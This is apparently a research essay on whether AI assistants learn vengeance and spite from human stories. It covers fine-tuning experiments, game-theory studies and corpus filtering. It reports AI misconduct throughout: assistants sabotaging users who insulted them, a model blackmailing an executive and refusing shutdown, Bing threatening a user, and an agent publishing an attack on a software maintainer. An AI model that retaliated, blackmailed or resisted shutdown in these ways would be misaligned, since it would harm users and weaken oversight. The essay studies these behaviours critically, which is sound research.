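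The resemblance between an assistant and a character can be hard to spot. In another experiment, the helpers differed only in the university on their mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of helpers from places like Harvard and Stanford 49.6 per cent of the time, and those of helpers from less prestigious universities 21.7 per cent of the time. It also moved towards the prestigious group's moral opinions. Nobody had trained the Assistant to think of itself as a Harvard graduate, but it may resemble one because it knows a lot about technical subjects.

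In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that stories about AIs did not shift the Assistant's traits significantly more than stories about people did. If an AI mainly copied other AIs, as one objection holds, stories about AIs should have had the most influence. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the result deserves a full study. For now, it suggests that a character's manner and role affect a model more than whether the character is human.

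A kind, competent character who takes revenge might therefore influence an assistant more than an obvious monster like Sauron, whom the Assistant hardly resembles. For example, Captain Nemo, in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, is a brilliant engineer and courteous host who patiently explains the ocean to his guests. He also rams a warship and watches its crew drown, because he blames its nation for the loss of his family and country.

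Nobody has tested this directly. The sabotage experiment used helpful characters who took revenge but had no cruel ones for comparison, and the affinity experiments compared characters whose habits were mostly harmless. Researchers could combine the two by writing stories in which kind characters avenge insults in one recognisable way and cruel characters in another.

Villains in the training text would still influence the Assistant in some conversations. If a user persuades it to play a villain, it comes to resemble those characters more than any others. It can also leave its usual character without anyone intending it to. Lu and colleagues found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, often cause models to drift away from the Assistant character.

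### Vengeance, spite or habit

Giving bad advice to someone who has just insulted you looks like vengeance. It can't be deterrence, because the helper in the stories stays friendly and the victim never learns that the advice was a punishment. For the same reason, Crockett and colleagues used hidden punishments to separate vengeance from deterrence in people.

However, the stories don't establish the helper's motive, because the researchers told Kimi-K2 to keep the narration neutral and not to describe anyone's thoughts. One reader might conclude that the helper wants to punish the insult, and another that the helper enjoys thwarting people and has been waiting for an excuse. A model might also learn a rule that involves neither motive, such as "after an outburst, give bad advice". The experiments with bees show that fine-tuning can instil rules that involve no motive, such as talking about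 bees whenever a user says "don't".

The rude messages in the stories and in the tests all contained a sentence in capitals, so a model might have learned to react partly to the capitals as well as the insults. Polite messages that use capitals to express delight would make a good control.

Researchers could look for a motive by varying what happens after the insult. Suppose the user's sister takes over the keyboard, apologises for her brother and asks her own question. A vengeful assistant would have no reason to harm her, a spiteful one might thwart her anyway, and one following a rule about outbursts would probably keep giving bad advice because the outburst was still in the conversation. Or the user might mention that the insult was a quotation from a play, which should leave a vengeful assistant with no wrong to avenge.

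By a purely behavioural standard, the fine-tuned Assistant has a disposition to retaliate. It gives harmful advice, unprompted, to users who have insulted it, and treats polite users well. Nobody has varied the conditions that would show whether this is vengeance, meaning a desire to punish wrongdoers, or only a learned rule about responding to outbursts. The distinction makes little difference to someone who follows the advice, but it matters a great deal to a developer, because an assistant that wants to punish wrongdoers could also harm people in conversations that contain no outburst.

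### A challenge to the persona selection model

Under the persona selection model, a training example changes the Assistant because it is evidence about what sort of character would write it. This explains some odd results well. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. Someone who used those names probably lived in the 19th century, so the model gave an answer from that period.

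The sabotage stories are harder to explain. When the Assistant writes a story about sabotage at a user's request, this suggests that it is a competent writer, not that it is a saboteur. In Anthropic's own analogy, a child who plays a bully in a school play doesn't become a bully, so the theory seems to predict that the stories wouldn't change the Assistant's character. The theory also doesn't easily explain the bees, because pretraining is unlikely to have produced a ready-made character who talks about bees when somebody says "don't".

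*Story Imprinting* offers a different explanation. Let *L*(story) be the model's internal state just after an insult in a story, and *L*(chat) its state just after an insult from a user. Fine-tuning teaches the model that a certain behaviour *B* follows the first state:

*L*(story) → *B*

If *L*(chat) is similar enough to *L*(story), *B* will follow *L*(chat) as well. *L*(story) involves a fictional human and *L*(chat) involves an AI in a conversation, but both involve a helpful adviser who has just been insulted, and the results suggest that this similarity is often enough. A dismissive adviser produces a less similar state, which explains the affinity effect.

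A defender of the persona selection model could accept nearly all of this. On a looser reading of the theory, the model learns from the stories that helpful people sabotage those who insult them, and the Assistant changes because the model represents it as a helpful person. This reading keeps the theory's central idea, that a model infers the Assistant's behaviour from what it has learned about similar characters. But it gives up the claim that training only selects among characters the model has already learned, and it makes the school play much less reassuring.

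If an existing character can acquire new reactions, an assistant can do something cruel without becoming a villain. In these experiments, the assistant still called itself an AI and remained helpful to everyone who was polite to it. A test for a generally malicious character could therefore miss the problem.

### Emotions drawn from stories

Fine-tuning experiments show that traits can pass from human characters to the Assistant, but fine-tuning also changes the model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap between characters and the Assistant without fine-tuning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character feels that emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all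 emotions to get an emotion vector for each word.

The vectors are not specific to the Assistant. When the researchers derived vectors from dialogues instead, the results were much the same whether the speakers were called "Human" and "Assistant" or "Person 1" and "Person 2". But adding a vector to the model's activity still changes the Assistant's behavior.

Sofroniew and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of Anthropic's blackmail test involving an executive's affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model too often recognised the test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time in one scenario. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it by the same amount towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

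Blackmail is harm as a means, since the threat might help the AI survive. Anger produced something closer to vengeance. Steering the Assistant slightly toward anger increased blackmail, but steering it strongly made it expose the affair to the whole company and write "Let him BURN". It gave up its only leverage over the executive, much as players in the ultimatum game give up money to punish an insulting offer. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as rage disrupting the Assistant's planning. They may be right, because strongly suppressing "calm" made the Assistant panic, and it told the whole company then too. Like other steering experiments, this one doesn't show how often anger would arise by itself.

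Their list of emotions includes "spiteful", which may be the closest anyone has come to isolating one of the three motives inside a model. The "spiteful" vector captures what a model writes when asked for a spiteful character, which may include plenty of ordinary hostility. Just before a response, this vector was less active in the finished assistant than in the base model. This supports the sceptic's view that post-training selects against such traits, but post-training also made "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, so it may have reduced strong emotion in general.

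Part of the evidence that these vectors represent emotions is weaker than it looks. Sofroniew and colleagues forbade the model to name the emotion in its stories, to show that the vectors capture more than a word. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar test with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Averaging these over a story was enough to identify the emotion, because a sad story uses sad vocabulary even if it never contains the word "sad". This criticism does not apply to the steering experiments, which are the evidence linking the vectors to the Assistant's behaviour.

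### The man in the desert

The idea that a story about a person could affect what an AI says about itself predates these experiments. In 2023, an early version of Anthropic's assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, tried to find the pretraining documents that influenced this answer.

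An influence function estimates how much more likely an answer would become if the model had trained on a document one more time. It does so without retraining, by comparing two directions:

influence ≈ *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

Here *g*(answer) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the answer more likely, and *g*(document) is the same for the document. *H* measures how sharply the model's errors grow as its parameters move in each direction. The influence is large when learning the document would also make the answer more likely.

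For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage came from a novel in which HAL tells the crew that he enjoys working with them. The second most influential, which doesn't mention computers, was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake. For a model about one sixty-fifth the size, the top passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Church of England bishops in colonial America. The larger model seems to have connected the assistant's refusal with a more general idea of trying to stay alive.

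The desert story was an exception, though, as most of the other passages that influenced the refusal were science fiction about lifelike AIs. When the assistant described a plan to make paperclips or a wish for superintelligence, the most influential passages were almost all articles about the dangers of AI. On this evidence, human stories contribute to how an AI talks about its own survival, but stories about AI contribute more. The method might give a different result for vengeance, which stories about people feature much more often than a wish not to be switched off.

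The estimates also have serious weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues computed them for the pretrained model, although the assistant had gone through further training, and they could search only a fraction of the corpus. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly in most settings across several tasks, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. The man in the desert is best treated as a suggestive example, and the later fine-tuning experiments provide more reliable evidence for what it suggests.

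### Why synthetic stories worked and web pages did not

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains and domination, and the models mostly became incoherent instead of malicious. This needs explaining, because if synthetic stories about people can change the Assistant, one might expect real writing about people to do so too. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the different results.

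| | *Story Imprinting* | Vetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | A language model | People |
| What the model practised | Writing a story for a user who asked for one | Answering a question with a web page |
| What the texts had in common | The same reaction to the same provocation | A broad theme, such as villainy |
| Who appeared in them | Mostly helpful advisers | Villains, abusers and many others |
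| How the researchers tested the model | Advice to polite and rude users | Eight open questions without insults |

The tests alone could explain part of the difference. After 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 never harmed a polite user, so it might well have passed Vetter and colleagues' test. Their result counts against the idea that villainous web pages make an assistant malicious towards everybody, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such pages make an assistant more likely to retaliate, because nobody provoked the models in their test.

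Vetter and colleagues also tested 23 internal features that cause misalignment. For each feature, they fine-tuned models on the 1,000 human-written pages that activated it most. As expected, the feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, but this didn't reliably lead the models to give coherent malicious answers.

The affinity effect may be one reason. A sinister character on a fan website is not much like the Assistant, so a model could learn a great deal about him without changing how it treats users. The polite advisers in the sabotage stories are much closer to what the Assistant already is. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link an existing character to the assistant's role. That link would be easier to form when the character is a helpful adviser. On this view, whether a character's cruelty passes to the Assistant depends more on how much the character resembles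 the Assistant than on how cruel the text is, which would explain the results of both experiments.

The conversational format seems to matter less. *Story Imprinting* also fine-tuned DeepSeek's base model on stories as ordinary documents, with no user or assistant, and the model's helpful characters still resembled the helpful characters in the stories. This setup is closer to pretraining. But mixing the stories with a large amount of other text, to imitate a pretraining corpus, substantially weakened the effect. Simpler habits had survived when stories were mixed with ordinary chatbot conversations.

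Dilution is therefore the most serious reason to doubt that these results apply to real training, in which helpful avengers like Nemo make up a tiny part of the corpus. Earlier research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to give a model a hidden behaviour, found that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant however large the corpus is. A rare kind of story could therefore matter if a corpus contained enough examples. But insults are common throughout a corpus, unlike the triggers that attackers choose. For every adviser who avenges an insult, there may be several who laugh it off, and a model learns from them as well.

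The third premise is thus true of small, synthetic datasets but unproven for pretraining. In a better test, researchers would train several copies of a base model on a large amount of ordinary text, along with human-written stories about capable, kind people who are insulted. The training data would differ only in how many of these people take revenge rather than forgive. The researchers would then give every copy the same post-training, insult each resulting assistant, and check whether the ones trained on more revenge gave worse advice.

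## Retaliation by AI systems, and causes of cruelty other than text

The assistants in *Story Imprinting* hardly ever sabotaged rude users until researchers fine-tuned them on stories about sabotage. Other researchers have looked for retaliation in models not trained to retaliate, mostly by having them play games for points. A few AI systems have also become hostile to people outside the laboratory. In each case, the model may have been copying aggrieved people, or something else may have caused its behavior.

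### Grudges that pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models play ten rounds of the game against each other and against simple programs. In each round, two cooperators earned 8 points each, and two defectors earned 5 each. If only one player defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. One program defected in the first round and then always cooperated, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Rewording the game made little difference.

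GPT-4's refusal looks like a grudge, but it also earned more points than forgiving the program would have. GPT-4 got 10 points in each of the last nine rounds, for a total of 90, instead of 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, including the first, when it had nothing to avenge. It became more forgiving when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. But a vengeful person might forgive a mistake too, so this result doesn't show what GPT-4's motive was.

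Newer models are hardly more forgiving. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6 and 0.3 per cent. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated whatever its opponent did, so its defections weren't retaliation.

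Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and most of the Claude models "strict reciprocators". The distinction is doubtful, because GPT-4.1 counts as a reciprocator although it cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso also ran the most advanced models only once per combination of game and opponent, and all of them now have successors. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour at the end of the game looks more like calculation than resentment, because it cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer punish it.

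Self-interest may also explain a result in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026). The game has the form of two firms choosing how much to produce. If *x*₁ is the agent's output and *x*₂ its rival's, producing slightly more changes the agent's profit at the rate

15 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂

The researchers simulated a betrayal by raising the rival's output to 5.625, and they call the agent's response, producing 5, retaliation. But both firms would also produce 5 if each maximised only its own profit, so the agent may have stopped cooperating without trying to hurt the rival. It cooperated again when the rival cut its output, and it showed less concern for the rival as the game neared its end.

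### Paying to punish

In these games, a player can profit from hurting an opponent. Punishment is harder to explain by self-interest when it reduces the punisher's own payoff. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models one-off chances to give up some of their payoff to punish a player who had refused to cooperate with them or with someone else. The table shows how often six of the models punished in 100 trials.

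| Model | When the model was the victim | When somebody else was the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| OpenAI o1 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 100 |

If these models bore personal grudges, we would expect them to punish most readily when they were the victims. None of the six punished more on its own behalf than on someone else's, and GPT-4o punished less. Vengeance can also be on another person's behalf, so the right-hand column could reflect a wish to see wrongdoers suffer, but it could equally reflect a view about what a fair-minded bystander should do.

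Models also seem to accept insultingly low offers fairly readily. In the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, five of the six models would on average accept 10 per cent of the money or less, while DeepSeek-R1 required about 22 per cent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that all the models it tested, except DeepSeek's, would accept less than people do.

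As bystanders, however, some models are much harsher than people. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an observer watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could spend up to 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. Everyone was anonymous and played only once, so the observer had nothing to gain. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1, as for the 1,017 people tested. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishment required more points. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the division went from 15–15 to 16–14, and the number of points required affected them less. Being asked about their emotions first made most of the models, like people, punish more.

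These models don't necessarily want revenge more than people do. A person can usually keep what they earn in an experiment, but a model has no use for points. When it gives up nine points to punish somebody, the choice may only reflect a judgment that unfairness deserves punishment, which would also explain why the number of points it has to give up matters so little.

Teo (2026) looked for retaliation more directly in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open model, played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, players put tokens into a shared pot and could then pay one token to take three from another player. In human groups, people who contribute little sometimes retaliate after others punish them. Qwen showed almost no sign of this, as the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was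 between −0.13 and 0.12. But the punishment prompts that Teo reproduces mention only what each player has just contributed, so the models may not have known whether anyone had punished them.

### Rivalry and betrayal

A test of spite should give the model no wrong to punish. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) let eight models choose how many points they and another model would receive. In one version, the options were 5 points for the model and 7 for its rival, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. Some models gave up points to lower their rival's score. In another version, a Qwen 3 model gave up four points to do this after seeing its rival make an aggressive choice.

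However, the instructions described a 100-point evaluation, and the researchers told each model whether it was ahead or behind. A model that treats this as a contest has a reason to lower its rival's score even if it bears the rival no ill will. The researchers also interpreted the models' choices inconsistently. Mistral Small and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept choosing the same option in one version of the game, but the researchers credited Mistral with fairness and suspected Claude of hiding a competitive motive behind ethical language.

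The experiment on people in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) would be a better model for a test of spite. Participants could spend their own tokens to destroy part of a stranger's bonus, and nobody gained from it. Researchers could give an assistant the same choice, tell it that the bonus belongs to a real person, and make no mention of winning. The assistant would look vengeful if it destroyed only the bonuses of people who had insulted it, and spiteful if it destroyed anybody's.

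*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of an agent's own group persecuted it for five rounds. On all 15 models, the agents stopped identifying with their group and did not recover by themselves. Four rounds after the persecution ended, favouritism towards the group in one setting was 2.3 if nothing was done, 6.1 if the persecutors apologised, 6.9 if they returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. An agent that cared only about its score might be expected to respond best to getting its points back. The preference for a reprimand resembles a human victim's wish for justice, but a reprimand also shows that most of the group is on the agent's side, which is a practical reason to favour the group again. Withdrawing favouritism is also much milder than taking revenge.

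### Do models react as people do?

If models learned from people how to react to a wrong, they should resemble people even in ways that don't affect the score. Some evidence suggests they do. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more unfair offers, as it does in people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour without instructions to play any particular person.

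*Sparks of Rationality* suggests an explanation that has little to do with resentment. The ultimatum game is famous, so its results probably appear many times in the training text, and a model could have learned from psychology papers that sad people reject unfair offers. The model would still be learning from human text, but from researchers' descriptions of slighted players rather than from what slighted people wrote themselves. Testing models on unfamiliar games would be more informative.

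*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found that models mention malice much less often than people do when explaining why an employee reported colleagues for misleading customers, or kept quiet about it. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of human answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on what the employee did, compared with at most 1 per cent of answers from Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. An irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair raised it to at most 7 per cent.

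They also checked whether the model detected malice that it didn't report. They trained detectors on short texts that were identical except for the sentence explaining why someone acted, then applied them to the model's internal activity as it rated a whistleblower's motives. The detector for a wish to harm found little more malice than the model reported. The study tested how a model judges others rather than how it behaves, but the result counts against the idea that an assistant simply reproduces the amount of malice in human writing. It fits better with the view that a model predicts malice mainly when the context supplies a reason for it, as an insult did in the sabotage stories.

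### Incidents outside the laboratory

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023. Within days it was arguing with users about what year it was. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he asked what it thought of him, it looked him up, called him a threat and told him it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. It also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack other computers, and urged him to leave his wife.

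Roose had spent two hours with the chatbot and invited it to describe its "shadow self", the hidden side of a personality in Jungian psychology. Von Hagen's question was much plainer. Microsoft had told the chatbot to keep its instructions secret, so the threat to him could have been a clumsy attempt to do its job, or an imitation of a machine defending itself, like HAL. Neither explanation accounts for the jealousy or the argument about the date. People in novels try to break up marriages far more often than machines in science fiction do. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards the episode as an effect of personas, and imitation of people seems the best explanation for much of it. Nobody outside Microsoft can confirm this without the company's training data.

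In a later episode, in February 2024, users circulated a prompt that addressed Microsoft's chatbot as "SupremacyAGI" and in which the user complained of being legally required to worship it. Understanding AI recounts that the chatbot played along and threatened one user with torture and death. Because the prompt strongly suggested the role of a tyrannical machine, the reply is good evidence that the model knew this AI archetype but poor evidence of how it behaved without such a prompt.

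Two years later, an AI agent acted on something that looks like a grievance. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh turned it down. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused him of "gatekeeping" and insisted that nothing was wrong with the code.

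It is unclear how much of this was the agent's own doing. When Shambaugh gave an update in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, nobody had admitted to running the agent. According to a later post, copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had left the agent running for six days after the attack and had switched it between models from several companies. 404 Media is sceptical of such agents in general, because people have often posed as them. An owner can also write instructions about an agent's personality, and telling it to stand up for itself might be enough to produce a post like this.

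If the agent did write the post unprompted, its style suggests that it imitated human writing. The post uses "Let that sink in", a cliché of indignant social media posts, and its charge of gatekeeping is one that rejected contributors have long made against software maintainers. Stories about oppressed robots may have contributed the complaint that Shambaugh was prejudiced against AI. But the agent also had a task, and publicly shaming a maintainer is one way to get code accepted. A useful test would have been to accept the code and see whether the agent took the post down. If its only goal was to get the code accepted, it would have had no further use for the attack.

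Instructions and feedback can also bring out cruelty that isn't retaliation. In July 2025, the X account of xAI's model Grok praised Hitler and posted graphic descriptions of rape. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions, which said, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct". Understanding AI suggests that the account then read users' reactions to its posts and tailored its posts to them, while the version of Grok on xAI's website did not change in the same way. The published instructions don't mention Hitler, so the model presumably drew the character from its training text, even though something else prompted it to play that part.

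### Four routes to spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk describe four ways training could produce a spiteful system, only one of which starts with human behaviour.

Training that rewards good bargains could favour AI systems that really are spiteful, because spite makes their threats credible. Suppose two systems are bargaining, and each would lose more by fighting than it could gain. A threat to fight from a purely calculating system is empty, because carrying it out would be a mistake. But if the rival can detect that a system would fight out of spite, it may give way. This works only if the motive is detectable. The Center cites theoretical work in which selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can observe them.

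In some competitions, harming rivals is a reliable way to score well. Because harm is a proxy for reward in these competitions, a system trained in them may learn to pursue harm for its own sake.

**Imitation.** If developers train a system to copy people who retaliate even when it does them no good, it may acquire their wish to retaliate. The Center is referring to training on human demonstrations and preferences, but pretraining on human text involves far more imitation. A system might even learn spiteful tactics from people who bear no ill will. For example, negotiators often wrongly assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them.

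Spite may also come from failed generalisation, when a harmless or useful tendency becomes spiteful in new situations. For example, a group of agents trained together might each be disposed to punish a single defection for ever. If the threat deters every defection, no agent has to carry it out, and training never penalises its severity. One of these agents might later meet a partner that defects by accident, and punish it for ever. The Center adds that training may favour an intrinsic wish to punish because it is simpler than working out when punishment is useful.

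The routes can also work together. A model might learn a vengeful character from novels, and competition might then reward it for playing that character more often. Removing cruel text would help in that case, but it would not reduce spite produced by competition alone.

### A game that rewards sabotage

A small game shows how the second route works. Two agents, A and B, start with 10 points each. Either can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. Each cell lists A's score, then B's.

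| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | 10, 10 | 7, 9 |
| **A sabotages B** | 9, 7 | 6, 6 |

To maximize its points, A should never sabotage B, because doing so always loses A a point. But if the developer rewards A for its lead over B, sabotage is better whatever B does. It turns a tie into a lead of 2 if B leaves A alone, and a deficit of 2 into a tie if B sabotages A. If both agents are trained this way, they end up with 6 points each instead of 10. Rewarding the lead is equivalent to setting *s* to 1 in the formula *x* − *sy* from the discussion of spite, so that a rival's loss counts as much as one's own gain.

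Selection can spread this behaviour quickly. Suppose a developer pairs up a large population of agents at random, replaces each loser with a copy of the winner and leaves ties alone. A peaceful agent survives only if it meets another peaceful agent, so if *q* is the peaceful share, the next generation's share is *q*². Starting from 90 per cent, the share falls to 81, 66, 43, 19 and then 3 per cent, while the average score drops from 9.6 to about 6.1. If the developer instead kept the agents with the highest average scores over many random pairings, the peaceful ones would win, because everyone would face the same mix of opponents and only the saboteurs would lose points by committing sabotage.

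The incentive also weakens in larger groups. If an agent pays *c* to take *h* from one of its *n* − 1 rivals, its score relative to the average rival changes by

*h*/(*n* − 1) − *c*

With *h* = 3 and *c* = 1, sabotage helps in a group of three, makes no difference in a group of four and hurts in larger groups. Much of the reinforcement learning used on language models compares several answers to the same question, but one answer can't lower another's score, so the comparison doesn't reward sabotage. The danger comes from training in which agents can affect one another and only the best of a few are kept. To avoid it, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests selecting agents on absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills.

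An agent trained on this game might still not be spiteful. It may have learned to want the lead and to use sabotage only as a way to get it. To find out, the developer could tell the agent that scores no longer count and see whether it still accepts a loss to hurt its rival.

### Telling imitation from selection

The two explanations make different predictions, at least when only one of them is at work.

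| What researchers could examine | If the model learned retaliation by imitation | If competitive training selected for it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the model | It appears before competitive training | It grows during competitive training |
| The scoring rule in training | Rewarding the lead makes little difference | It grows when training rewards the lead |
| An apology that can't affect the score | The model often relents, as people do | The model ignores it |
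| The number of rivals in training | Little effect | It is weaker with more rivals |
| Stories of revenge in the corpus | It weakens without them | Little effect |

Existing comparisons offer only hints. In Li and Shirado's experiments, OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, cooperated less than the companies' ordinary models but also punished less. That looks like a shift towards self-interest rather than spite. For DeepSeek and Claude, the effect on punishment varied from game to game. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. These large, opposite changes suggest that a developer's training methods strongly affect cooperation. But the models also differ in size and probably in training text, and a model can refuse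 to cooperate without being cruel.

A direct test would need four copies of a model, two pretrained on a corpus that includes revenge stories and two on a corpus without them. Researchers would then train one copy from each pair on games that reward scoring points, and the other on games that reward scoring more than the opponent. If both copies trained to outscore opponents still accepted losses to hurt them after the reward ended, competition would be enough to produce the behaviour. If both copies pretrained on revenge stories retaliated against people who insulted them, text would be enough. If only the copy with both kinds of training became cruel, it would have learned a character from the text that competition then rewarded.

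## Whether human cruelty is harder to filter out than stories of evil AI

The argument's fourth premise is that developers cannot filter cruel motives out of a corpus completely or easily, and that this makes human cruelty a harder problem than science fiction. A developer who wanted to keep HAL out of a corpus could start by deleting every page that contains "HAL 9000", but no search phrase would find a grudge like Tom's against Ruth.

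Researchers have pretrained models on a corpus with very little text about AI, but nobody seems to have pretrained a model on one without text about revenge. The evidence about human cruelty comes from experiments that filtered something else, usually rude language.

### A corpus without AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they first removed nearly everything about AI, using a list of almost 700 terms. They dropped any page that mentioned a fictional machine such as Skynet, a company such as OpenAI or a technical term such as "large language model". They also dropped any page that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "evil".

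The list flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining text. Much of the flagged text had nothing to do with evil machines. Technical terms such as "neural networks" triggered the filter most often, and it also caught articles about ecology and government. Tice and colleagues accepted these false positives because they wanted to miss as little as possible. They designed the list to catch all 230 examples of conflict between people and intelligent non-humans in a set of labelled documents, while removing less than a tenth of the corpus.

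They also trained models on extra documents, written by other language models, in which AIs behaved well or badly. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text. To test each model, they described situations and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can secretly build in loyalty to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. After post-training, they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

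| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 9% |
| AI text removed, plus well-behaved AIs | 4% | 7% |

Removing the AI text helped, but adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the ordinary corpus helped far more. The researchers had written those documents to match the test questions, so they also used 1,503 textbook questions that the documents were not written to match. On these, filtering cut the rate from 40 to 22 per cent, while adding the documents instead cut it to 6 per cent.

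Part of the apparent benefit of filtering may reflect how well the models handled the test. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent, but a model that guessed would choose it half the time. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position on the page, which pulls the average towards 50 per cent because the researchers tried both orders. After post-training the gap was only 6 points, and it was 2 points for models also trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

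The model given documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. But when the researchers added such documents only in midtraining, the model still chose the misaligned action 42 per cent of the time after post-training. The effects of text added late in training may be harder to undo.

### What survived the removal

Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality test with about 8,000 questions, some of them about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One question is whether it is all right to destroy Fatme's business as payback for damage to one's own. Hacking into Fatme's systems or spreading rumours counts as psychopathic on the test, although the motive is plainly revenge.

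Before post-training, the model trained without text about AI scored higher on these dark traits than the ordinary one. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned little about how an AI should behave, which made its answers closer to random. Models trained on text about well-behaved AIs scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Post-training removed most of these differences, and the researchers consider the remaining ones inconclusive. The test doesn't score vengeance separately, so we can't use it to determine whether a model trained without text about AI would be any less vengeful.

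In a more revealing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. All four showed emergent misalignment, and no choice of pretraining text consistently protected against it. After training on bad medical advice, the model pretrained without text about AI wrote that men should make most decisions in all aspects of life and that society should strictly enforce gender roles.

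Filtering out nearly all stories about evil machines did not make the malicious character in emergent misalignment harder to bring out, as it should have if those stories were the main source. This favours the view that much of the character comes from text about people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the filter must have missed some stories and the fine-tuning itself could have taught the models a good deal. Still, removing science fiction from the training text probably wouldn't remove the malice.

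### How the two tasks compare

The table sets out how the two filtering tasks differ.

| | Stories of evil AI | Human cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A fraction of the 9.3 per cent that a very broad filter caught | News, history, fiction and everyday quarrels throughout the corpus |
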